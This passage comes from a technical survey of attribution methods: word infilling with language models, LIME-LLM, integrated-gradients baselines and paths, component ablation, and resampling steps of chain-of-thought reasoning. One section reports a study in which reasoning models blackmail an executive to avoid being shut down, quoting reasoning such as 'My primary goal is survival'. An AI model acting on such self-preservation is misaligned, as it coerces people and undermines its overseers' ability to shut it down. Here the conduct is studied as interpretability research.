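A fill took 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, so the sliding patch would need almost two hours. The sliding patch and LIME need so few fills because they use only one for each altered image. Using ten fills per position, as Zintgraf and colleagues did, would raise the sliding patch's time from 15 minutes to nearly two and a half hours. FIDO does not visit every position and takes about a minute per image.

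Larger regions reduce computation but give a coarser map and leave holes that are harder to fill. A surrogate may take less time for someone with many images to explain. The surrogate that Yeh and colleagues used for 50 ImageNet classes took about as long to train as the sliding-patch inpainting took for three or four images, though on different hardware.

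## Replacing words and reasoning steps with text from a language model

A text classifier can run on a sentence with a word deleted, but the remaining text is often broken. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives the example "It 's a masterpiece.", which becomes "It 's a ." If a classifier treats bad grammar as a sign of a negative review, deleting almost any word from a positive review lowers its score, so almost every word looks important. In a negative review, the bad grammar hides the effect of deleting a word, because the classifier also labels the broken sentence negative.

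Replacing the word with a special token causes a similar problem. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) show this in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the classifier's probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, while replacing it with the word "a" lowered it only to 0.977. Most of the comma's apparent importance in the first test therefore comes from the padding token.

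### Averaging over a language model's proposals

Both of these 2020 papers fill the gap with a masked language model, a network trained to guess hidden words from the text on either side. They use BERT, which gives a probability for each of the 30,522 words and word pieces in its vocabulary. The methods hide word $i$, run the classifier $f$ on the sentence with each proposal $w$ in the gap, and average the outputs:

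$$\bar f_i = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the rest of the sentence. This is the conditional value function with every word known except one. Harbecke and Alt's method, OLM, scores the word by the difference in probability, $f(x) - \bar f_i$. Input marginalization, the method of Kim and colleagues, uses the difference in log odds, as Zintgraf and colleagues did for images.

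Suppose a classifier gives the review "The acting is superb." a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the language model has only three proposals for the last word:

| Proposal | Probability from the language model | Classifier's output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.190 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| terrible | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

The products add up to 0.605. The OLM score of "superb" is 0.95 − 0.605 = 0.345, and its input marginalization score is $\log_2(0.95/0.05) - \log_2(0.605/0.395) \approx 3.6$.

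Computing the full sum over a real vocabulary takes many classifier runs. Kim and colleagues skip proposals with a probability below 0.00001, which cuts the average number of runs per word from 30,522 to 791 and hardly changes the scores. OLM draws 100 proposals at random instead.

Harbecke and Alt illustrate OLM with the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." BERT's replacements for "forced" included "familiar", "cold", "warm" and "beautiful". The classifier's probability of "negative" stayed near 1 with "familiar" or "cold", but fell below 0.001 with "warm" or "beautiful". OLM therefore gave "forced" a high score, while deletion and the gradient methods they tried did not. Across three tasks, the correlation between OLM's scores and those from deletion ranged from 0.25 to 0.60. The two methods disagree, but these correlations don't show which is right.

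The scores also depend on the language model. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on movie reviews and left the classifier unchanged, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and the score of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321.

### When the context gives the word away

The average includes the original word. If the language model gives that word a probability of $q$, and the classifier's average output over the other proposals is $r$, the OLM score is

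$$f(x) - \big[q\,f(x) + (1-q)\,r\big] = (1-q)\,\big(f(x) - r\big).$$

The first factor, $1 - q$, shrinks the score towards zero as the word becomes easier to guess. The second is the effect of changing the word. In the example, $q$ is 0.2, so the score is 0.8 × 0.431 = 0.345. If the context made "superb" 98% certain, the score would be 0.02 × 0.431, or about 0.009, even though the classifier and the effect of changing the word were the same. Log odds shrink in the same way unless the classifier is almost certain of its answer.

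Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found that BERT often guesses the missing word. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's OLM score cannot exceed 0.0003. Across three datasets, BERT's first guess was the missing word 49% to 65% of the time, and when it was right, it gave the word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. At those values of $q$, the score keeps only 14% to 19% of the word's effect.

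Pham and colleagues also randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer three times. The input marginalization scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time, so the scores for those words give no information about the classifier. As with the inpainted patch of a freight car, a score near zero is correct for a conditional value function but misleads anyone who wants to know what the classifier uses.

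Leaving the original word out of the average would remove the factor $1-q$. But if that word is highly predictable, the language model gives every alternative a very low probability. In a review that calls a film a good stepping stone for its director, for example, "stepping" might be replaced with "rolling". The method would then rely on the kind of unnatural text it was meant to avoid.

### Does the more natural text help?

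Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization by replacing the highest-scoring words with BERT's proposals and measuring how fast the classifier's probability fell. Their method beat those that replace words with the padding token or the token for unknown words. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result, then added plain deletion, both as a way to score words and as a way to test the scores. The table gives the area under the probability curve, where lower is better.

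| Data | Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words using BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Input marginalization | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| Movie reviews | Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Input marginalization | 0.391 | 0.282 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletion | 0.251 | 0.333 |

Input marginalization and deletion each score better on the test that removes words the same way the method does, so neither test shows which is better. In four other comparisons, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization was better than deletion. For example, deletion agreed more closely with the words people had highlighted.

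One reason is that deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points. LIME removes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points, so natural replacements can help more there. When Pham and colleagues had BERT fill the gaps in LIME's altered sentences, the importance scores did slightly but consistently better in tests that retrain the classifier without the highest-scoring words, but they did not agree better with human highlights. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) instead train the classifier on texts with missing words, so that such texts are no longer unusual to it.

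### Fills written to order

Large language models can follow instructions about what to put in a gap. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write LIME's altered sentences. An earlier method, LLiMe, had a language model paraphrase the whole text, which can change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once and makes it hard to tell which change mattered. To avoid this, LIME-LLM uses masks that list the words to keep and the words to replace. The language model writes exactly one sentence for each mask, copying the kept words verbatim. LIME then fits its linear model to the classifier's outputs on 20 such sentences.

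Half of the sentences are neutral infills, where the language model must choose words that keep the classifier's original label. The other half are boundary infills, where it must choose words that move the text towards a different label. The instructions for boundary infills forbid synonyms of important words, because the model might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor" and leave the label unchanged.

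An infill written this way is fluent, but it is not drawn from the conditional distribution, because it depends on a label as well as the kept words. Mixing neutral and boundary infills in the right proportions could restore that distribution. In the "superb" example, the positive words have a total probability of 0.7 and an average output of 0.843, while "terrible" has a probability of 0.3 and an output of 0.05. Weighting by 0.7 and 0.3 gives the earlier average of 0.605. An even split gives 0.446, which raises the word's score from 0.345 to 0.504.

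The difference is larger for predictable words. If "superb" had a probability of 98% and "terrible" were the only alternative, the conditional score would be 0.018, but the even split would give 0.45. Writing to a label thus avoids the near-zero scores of input marginalization, but the score then reflects how far a change of wording could move the classifier, even if the new words are unlikely.

LIME-LLM tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, so that the language model's replacements can change the label. This also complicates the explanation, because the evidence for which words matter then depends partly on a prior guess.

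### The reported gains of LIME-LLM

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers with 50 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets: movie reviews (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain), and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). The ground truth was the set of words that people consider responsible for the label. HateXplain already included annotations of these words. According to the paper's main text, two people annotated the other two datasets, but according to its appendix, those two people checked annotations written by a language model.

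The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen marked word above a randomly chosen unmarked one. A random ranking scores 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

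LIME-LLM's scores are 34%, 87% and 135% higher than LIME's. The two larger gains, on HateXplain and CoLA, are less impressive than they look because LIME scored far below chance on both. Reversing LIME's rankings would have given 0.664 on HateXplain and 0.745 on CoLA, both better than LIME-LLM. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA to broken sentences carrying no signal about grammar, but a lack of signal would produce a score near 0.5. The problem may have been the signs of LIME's word scores. LIME-LLM's scores are 10% to 29% higher than those of SHAP, which also deletes words.

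Agreement with people is an indirect test of an explanation. If a classifier relies on the wrong words, as the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host", an accurate explanation should differ from human judgement. The results support the claim that fluent replacements produce highlights closer to human judgement, but don't establish that those highlights are more accurate. Explaining one text took about 23 seconds.

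### Resampling a step of reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hundreds of sentences long, before they answer. Removing one sentence to test whether it influenced the answer can leave unrealistic text, just as removing a word can. The later sentences may also depend on the removed one, because the model wrote them after it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, discard everything from the chosen sentence onwards and let the same model write a new sentence and a new ending. The replacement is a sample from the model's own distribution given the earlier text. As in the causal value function of Heskes and colleagues, everything that depends on the changed part also changes.

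They used a fictional scenario in which a company's AI assistant reads emails and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is also having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail and produced 100 new continuations from every sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is

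$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big],$$

where $A$ is the outcome when the model continues from the original sentence, and $A'$ the outcome when it continues from a resampled sentence $T_i$. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements that differ from the original in meaning, according to a network that compares sentences.

### Content that comes back

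If we replace a sentence in a model's reasoning, the model may write the same idea a few lines later. Suppose we replace a proposal to threaten an executive with a remark about the time, and the model repeats the proposal in the next sentence. The outcome would hardly change, so the original sentence would look unimportant.

Macar and colleagues therefore repeat the resampling:

1. Resample from the chosen sentence and find the sentence in the new continuation that is closest to it in meaning.
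2. If the two are similar enough, resample again from that point.
3. Stop when no similar sentence appears, and count the rounds.

They call the count the sentence's resilience. A second importance measure compares outcomes using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

All types of sentence seemed about equally important under the simple measure, but under the stricter one, sentences that formed a plan stood out, and statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect. The importance of these statements was about 0.001 to 0.003, which for an outcome with even odds corresponds to a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. The statements also disappeared after only about one to four rounds. This is evidence against such statements being the reason for the blackmail, although the models could pursue self-preservation without writing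 about it.

### Sentences from somewhere else

Earlier studies often edited chains of thought by hand. Macar and colleagues compared this kind of editing with resampling by trying to discourage blackmail and whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested an alternative. Some were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from the same model in a different context. In the resampled version, the model generated many sentences at the point of insertion, and the researchers chose ones with the intended meaning.

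The effects of the inserted sentences on the final decision clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some types eliminated the behaviour. The gap between inserted and resampled sentences was much smaller in the text right after the insertion. The table shows how often the model ignored the new sentence and how often it changed its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: new plan | Maths: ignored | Maths: new plan |
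|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones but barely affected the final decision. The models seem to have departed briefly from their original plan and then returned to it. The models ignored handwritten sentences least often in mathematics, so the advantage of resampling may not extend to every kind of task.

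The handwritten and resampled sentences also differed in content. A typical handwritten one was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one could respond directly to the previous line, as in "However, that's speculative." Resampled sentences may therefore have worked better partly because they were more specific. Insertions that an AI agent constructed with access to the model's word probabilities still worked less well than resampled sentences.

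### How models recover from inserted steps

A larger study shows how robust reasoning models can be to edits in their chains of thought. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of nine open-weight models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They made seven kinds of edit at five points in each chain. The edits included a wrong step, an invented fact, an unrelated Wikipedia passage, random characters and a paraphrase of the chain so far. The models then continued each edited chain eight times.

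In most settings, the models still answered nearly all the problems correctly in at least five of the eight continuations. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. After an insertion, the models often wrote "Wait" or expressed doubt about the previous step. Such expressions normally made up about 15% of sentences, but they spiked right after the edit and returned to normal within about five sentences.

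Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it preserved the meaning. It removed most expressions of doubt from the existing text, and the models continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Recovering from the other edits could take much more text: an unrelated Wikipedia passage made the rest of the reasoning more than three times as long on average.

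A model that gives the same answer after an error is inserted into its reasoning may have used that reasoning to find and correct the error, so the unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignores its reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues also chose problems that every model could solve, which made recovery easier than it would be on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

The models may not recognize the edit as tampering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four open models whether someone had altered their chains. Their accuracy was only modestly above chance when the prompt warned them about possible edits, and at chance when it didn't. They did no better on their own chains than on chains from other models. When told that a chain contained an irrelevant inserted step, they could often locate it, with success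 rates from 42.5% to 89.5%. So a model can detect that an inserted sentence doesn't fit, and correct it, without identifying it as someone else's writing.

### Steps the model would have replaced anyway

Resampling can also give a near-zero score to a predictable step, just as input marginalization does to a predictable word. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) scores a step by how much it changes the probability of reaching the final answer, compared with the average over everything the model might have written next. If the model would almost always write the same step, or reach the same answer by another route, the score is close to zero even when the solution logically requires the step.

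Du and colleagues defend this result because the step adds nothing to what one could already predict about the model. In one model's mathematics solutions, fewer than 2% of the steps changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Two steps in a geometry solution looked like routine self-checks, but one had no effect, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

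Macar and colleagues avoid some of this shrinkage by discarding replacements that mean the same as the original. Du and colleagues point out that this makes the estimate noisy when the model is nearly certain what to write next. If only 2 of 100 replacements differ in meaning, the result depends on two continuations. The divergence in Macar and colleagues' formula also measures only the size of a change in outcomes, not whether the step made a particular answer more or less likely.

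Even strictly removing a step can fail to reveal its role if other parts of the chain contain the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on single steps revealed little about their functions, because models could recover the answer from the remaining steps. Many steps also come too late to affect the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer often becomes fixed in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the chains by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

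An influence can also be spread over so many sentences that none of them scores highly. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first part of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The longer the copied part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

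### The cost in continuations

At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 100 sentences requires 10,000 continuations. Each is about half as long as the chain on average, so the model generates as much text as in 5,000 complete chains. Resampling repeatedly to remove an idea requires even more. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the main limitation and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

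Du and colleagues used 50 continuations per step, but reasoning chains in their data could have more than 1,000 steps. They left out chains with more than 600 steps and ran most of their experiments on models with the long reasoning mode switched off.

Spreading the continuations over many chains takes less compute. To study how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences from different chains and averaged their effects. Remarks that the only question was whether to interview the candidate raised the share of "yes" decisions by up to 7.5 percentage points. This method works when the same kinds of sentence recur across chains, but it gives an average effect for each kind and can't explain one particular answer.

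## Realistic baselines and paths for gradient methods

Removing regions of an image one at a time can take thousands of runs of the model. Gradient methods are faster because a single backward pass through a neural network computes the gradient for every pixel, which is how fast the output changes as that pixel changes. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a classifier is already certain that a photograph shows a dog, slightly darkening one pixel has almost no effect, so every gradient is close to zero.

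Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, gets around this by collecting gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The usual baseline for images is black, so the picture fades in as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. In practice, a program computes the gradients at up to a few hundred points on the line and averages them.

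The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. This holds because each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of each feature's gradient times the distance that feature moves, and these changes add up to the total change in output. The same argument works for any continuous path between the two points.

The black baseline is unrealistic because few training sets contain black images, and so are the images along the line, since each is a dimmed copy of the input. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) gives an example in which a network's predictions hardly changed along most of the line and then shifted sharply near the baseline, where the images are least like real ones.

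### What a black baseline hides

Suppose a scan has two regions, a centre and its surroundings, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.8 everywhere, and a disease turns the centre black. A classifier outputs the brightness of the surroundings minus that of the centre, which is 0 for a healthy scan and 0.8 for a diseased one. The gradients are constant, 1 for the surroundings and −1 for the centre, so each region's score is its gradient times the difference in its brightness between the diseased scan and the baseline.

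| Baseline | Centre | Surroundings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| White | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Scans from the data, half of them diseased | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Healthy version of the same scan | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

With a black baseline, the centre gets zero attribution because it is already black, which makes the factor $x_i - x'_i$ zero however strongly the classifier reacts to that region. All the attribution goes to the surroundings, which look the same in healthy and diseased scans.

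The third row uses expected gradients, which averages the scores over baselines $x'$ drawn from the data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big].$$

The scores now add up to $f(x)$ minus the model's average output over the baselines. The method finds the right region in this example, but half the baselines are diseased scans with the same black centre, and these contribute nothing to the centre's score.

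Expected gradients uses real images as baselines, but the images between each baseline and the input are unrealistic. The midpoint between a photograph of a kitchen and one of a dog, for example, shows the two superimposed. Like marginal sampling, expected gradients draws replacement values without regard to the input. It also has to follow a separate line from each baseline to the input.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, avoid that extra computation by drawing the baselines from the original straight line. They prove that this is the same as weighting each gradient by a number that rises from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input, so following the line once is enough. With uniform sampling, random noise in the gradients causes only a third as much variance in the scores. But if a gradient is constant, its score halves while the standard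 deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise is larger relative to the score. The images on the line are also no more realistic, because the line is unchanged.

### Healthy versions of a diseased scan

The last row of the table uses a counterfactual baseline, a version of the same scan without the disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) requires a medical baseline to be a plausible scan, close to the one being explained, in which the classifier detects no evidence of the disease. If the baseline differs from the scan only in the diseased pixels, all other pixels get zero attribution.

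Real patients rarely have such a scan, so Geiger and colleagues generate one in two ways. In the first, an optimizer adjusts the scan's code in a variational autoencoder until the classifier labels the decoded image healthy. In the second, a diffusion model adds noise to the scan and then removes it while steering towards the healthy class. The diffusion method does not use the classifier, so it cannot simply exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

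They tested both on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and manometry recordings, which show pressure in the oesophagus as an image. In manometry, disease can appear as missing pressure, as with the black centre. The table shows the share of the total attribution that fell outside the marked diseased region.

| Explanation | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black baseline | 85% | 92% | 65% |
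| Blurred scan as baseline | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Expected gradients, 50 training scans | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Expected gradients, 50 healthy training scans | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Healthy version from the autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Healthy version from the diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Scan minus the autoencoder's healthy version | 87% | 97% | 89% |

Using only healthy training scans as baselines barely improved expected gradients, so the benefit comes from matching the baseline to the patient. The method in the last row uses no gradients and performs much worse than integrated gradients with the same healthy version of the scan. The generator makes small changes all over the image, and multiplying by the gradients reduces the weight of changes that don't affect the classifier.

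Even with the best baselines, most of the attribution fell outside the diseased region. On chest X-rays, the diffusion model's healthy version was only two percentage points better than a blurred scan. The measure also assumes that the classifier uses the same regions doctors would. Geiger and colleagues checked this by taking the scores from the black baseline and setting those outside the diseased region to zero. If the classifier relied mainly on that region, removing the highest-scoring pixels of this map should have lowered its confidence quickly, but confidence did not fall quickly on any of the three datasets. Either the classifier uses other parts of the scan or the altered pixels distort the test, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

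A counterfactual baseline can hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose the classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. If the generator leaves the label unchanged in the baseline, the label gets zero attribution, just as black pixels do with a black baseline.

### How the path divides the total

A realistic baseline still leaves the choice of path. Take the earlier population in which half the people are short and light and the other half are tall and heavy. Let $h$ and $w$ run from 0 (short, light) to 1 (tall, heavy), and let the risk model be

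$$f(h, w) = 0.1 + 0.2h + 0.8w - 0.4hw.$$

This matches the earlier outputs at the four corners. To explain the risk of someone tall and heavy, we can start from someone short and light and take any of three paths.

| Path | Height | Weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both change together | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Height first, then weight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Weight first, then height | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

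Completeness holds for all three, so it doesn't help choose between them. The scores differ because of the interaction term, $-0.4hw$. Without it, every path would give 0.2 to height and 0.8 to weight. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat the baseline and the path as assumptions that a study should report with its attributions.

None of the three paths is realistic. The straight path passes through people of medium build, and the other two pass through tall, light people or short, heavy ones. When the data form separate groups, no continuous path from one group to another stays within the data.

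### Paths through a generative model

When the data are connected, a generative model may find a more realistic path. Decoding points on a path between two autoencoder codes produces a gradual sequence of generated images.

Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, developed this idea for a network that predicts RNA splicing, the process by which a cell keeps or skips segments of a gene called exons. An all-zero baseline makes little sense because it includes an exon of length zero. To find what makes an exon specific to the brain, they instead used baselines from exons that every tissue keeps. They tried paths that follow a straight line and paths that step between nearest neighbours, using both the original features and the autoencoder's codes. The splicing network takes these codes as its input, so paths between them suit it.

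A straight line between codes can still take a long detour through the images. Manifold integrated gradients, which Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, introduced, looks for the path of codes $\gamma$ that minimizes

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \left\|\frac{d\,g(\gamma(t))}{dt}\right\|^2 dt,$$

where $g$ is the decoder. The result is a geodesic, the shortest route as measured by how much the decoded images change. An algorithm approximates it by placing a chain of codes between the endpoints and adjusting them to make successive images more alike. The method then collects the classifier's gradients along the decoded images.

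Zaher and colleagues found that the resulting maps looked cleaner and were harder to manipulate through tiny changes to the image that alter the explanation but not the classifier's output. However, they trained their classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the decoded images were the same kind of input as the training data. This would not be true for an existing classifier trained on photographs.

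Reconstruction also changes what the scores explain. If a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 but gives its reconstruction only 0.6, a path that ends at the reconstruction divides the 0.6. Geiger and colleagues tested a related method, latent integrated gradients, which computes the scores entirely within a generator's latent space. On brain scans, the method placed 84% of the attribution outside the tumour, compared with 65% for ordinary integrated gradients with a black baseline.

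Later methods use different paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients as combining a path close to the data with an earlier rule that changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Another method builds its path with a diffusion model. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) uses a learned flow that transforms one probability distribution into another, but does not prove that the path stays on the data manifold.

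### Do latent paths give better scores?

Martino and Tschiatschek compared eleven attribution methods on six standard ImageNet classifiers, including their own method, FRInGe, which follows a path defined by the classifier's predictions. The table gives deletion scores for four of the other methods, computed by blurring the highest-scoring pixels (lower is better). Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it.

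| Classifier | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients | Manifold | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.271 | 0.267 | 0.281 | 0.174 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.178 | 0.165 | 0.197 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.226 | 0.205 | 0.238 | 0.128 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.278 | 0.261 | 0.288 | 0.166 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.324 | 0.296 | 0.333 | 0.206 |
| VGG-19 | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.190 | 0.098 |

The manifold method did slightly worse than ordinary integrated gradients on all six classifiers. On the insertion score, which restores the pixels instead, it did slightly better on three and slightly worse on the other three. The blur method's large lead may be partly due to the test, which also uses blurring.

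This was a rough version of the manifold method. It used a frozen, pretrained autoencoder and a path of only 12 points, which the algorithm adjusted in at most three sweeps. Both endpoints were reconstructions. It also averaged the gradients of the class probability instead of integrating the gradients of the classifier's raw score along each segment, so completeness is not guaranteed.

Kim and colleagues used 200 steps and reached a similar result. Their measure is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Across three ImageNet classifiers, it ranged from 0.159 to 0.240 for integrated gradients, 0.150 to 0.233 for the enhanced version and 0.160 to 0.235 for the manifold version. But the latent paths also started from a black image, which an autoencoder trained on photographs is unlikely to represent well, and this limits how much a realistic path can help.

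Kim and colleagues' own spectral method, which needs no generative model, had the highest scores, from 0.342 to 0.378. It breaks the difference between the black image and the photograph into components and adds the largest first, so broad shapes appear before fine detail. Its intermediate images don't look like photographs. On these tests, adding fine detail late seems to help more than keeping the path realistic, though both comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method.

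### Moving only through observed people

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) routes the path through real records instead of using a generative model. The paper's network predicts Parkinson's disease from a brain scan and 1,654 genetic variants. A person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the network converts each count into a learned list of numbers, called an embedding. It has no embedding for 0.5 copies, so the usual straight-line path between genotypes is undefined. A straight line can be drawn between embeddings, but it passes through combinations that nobody in the data has.

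The alternative works as follows:

1. Link each person in the training data to the five others whose genotypes differ from theirs at the fewest variants.
2. Choose a person without the disease as the baseline, and find the shortest chain of links to the person being explained.
3. Integrate the gradients along straight segments between the embeddings of successive people in the chain.
4. Repeat with other baselines and average the scores.

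The segments between people are still unobserved, but they are shorter than a direct line from the baseline to a person. On average, a person differed from the baseline at 612 variants and from their nearest neighbour at 198.

Everyone in the chain must match both the baseline and the explained person wherever those two agree, so that a variant gets no credit if both have the same number of copies. If no such chain exists, the method uses the direct line. Two people who differ at 612 variants agree at the other 1,042, and anyone between them has to match at all 1,042. The dataset has only 217 people, so such a person should rarely exist. That is hard to reconcile with the reported average of 4.1 links per chain, and Niwarthana and colleagues don't report how often the method fell back on the direct line.

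The gradients varied about a tenth as much from step to step along the chains as along the direct line, and the two rankings shared only 38% of their top 100 variants. When the top variants were reset one at a time to test the rankings, the deletion score was 0.39 for the chains and 0.48 for the direct line. Kernel SHAP, with replacement values from observed genotypes, also scored 0.39.

A simulation with 30 planted causal variants gave a clearer test. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.018 for a random one. With 2,000 people and variants that acted independently, the chains scored 0.62 and the direct line 0.61, so the path made almost no difference, as the height and weight formula would suggest. When the variants interacted, the chains scored 0.57 and the direct line 0.31. With only 200 people, about the size of the real dataset,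 those scores fell to 0.19 and 0.11, so Niwarthana and colleagues treat their rankings from the real data as weak evidence about any single variant.

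## Replacing the activity of components inside a network

Every method so far scores a network's inputs. Researchers often study what an internal part of a language model does by switching it off and seeing how the output changes. This is called ablation. The parts are usually attention heads, which move information between words; MLP blocks, which process the information held at each word; and the individual neurons in those blocks.

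As with a removed pixel, the researcher has to choose a replacement, because later layers still need numbers from the component.

### Five replacements

- Zero ablation writes zeros.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over many inputs.
- Resample ablation writes its output on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation writes its output on a matched input that differs only in the relevant detail. For "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the matched input has other names in the same places.
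- Optimal ablation writes the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

Suppose a component outputs a single number, which is 2, 2, 3 and 9 on four inputs. The rest of the model adds this number to its other evidence, so changing the number changes the model's output by the same amount.

| Ablation | Replacement | Average change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (2 + 2 + 3 + 9)/4 = 4 |
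| Mean | 4 | (2 + 2 + 1 + 5)/4 = 2.5 |
| Resample | 2, 2, 3 or 9, at random | (2 + 2 + 2 + 5)/4 = 2.75 |
| Optimal | 2 (anything up to 3 does as well) | (0 + 0 + 1 + 7)/4 = 2 |

In the resample row, each number in brackets is an average over the four possible draws. All four replacements remove the same information, because none of them depends on the input. Yet the component looks twice as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation.

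Resample ablation applies marginal sampling to components inside the network. Conditional sampling is harder to apply there, because earlier layers fully determine a component's output. If everything earlier stays fixed, the only value that fits is the original one. Counterfactual ablation is a compromise that takes the replacement from a matched input. Because that input is so similar to the original, the replacement fits the rest of the activity fairly well, but it can still carry information about the original input.

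### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the replacement as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_a(X), f(X)\big)\big],$$

where $f_a(X)$ is the model's output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the original one. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

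They argue that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes the information the component carried about the input, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. If a head encodes which name comes next, resampling may give later layers a name that appears nowhere in the sentence, and that contradiction may never have occurred in training.

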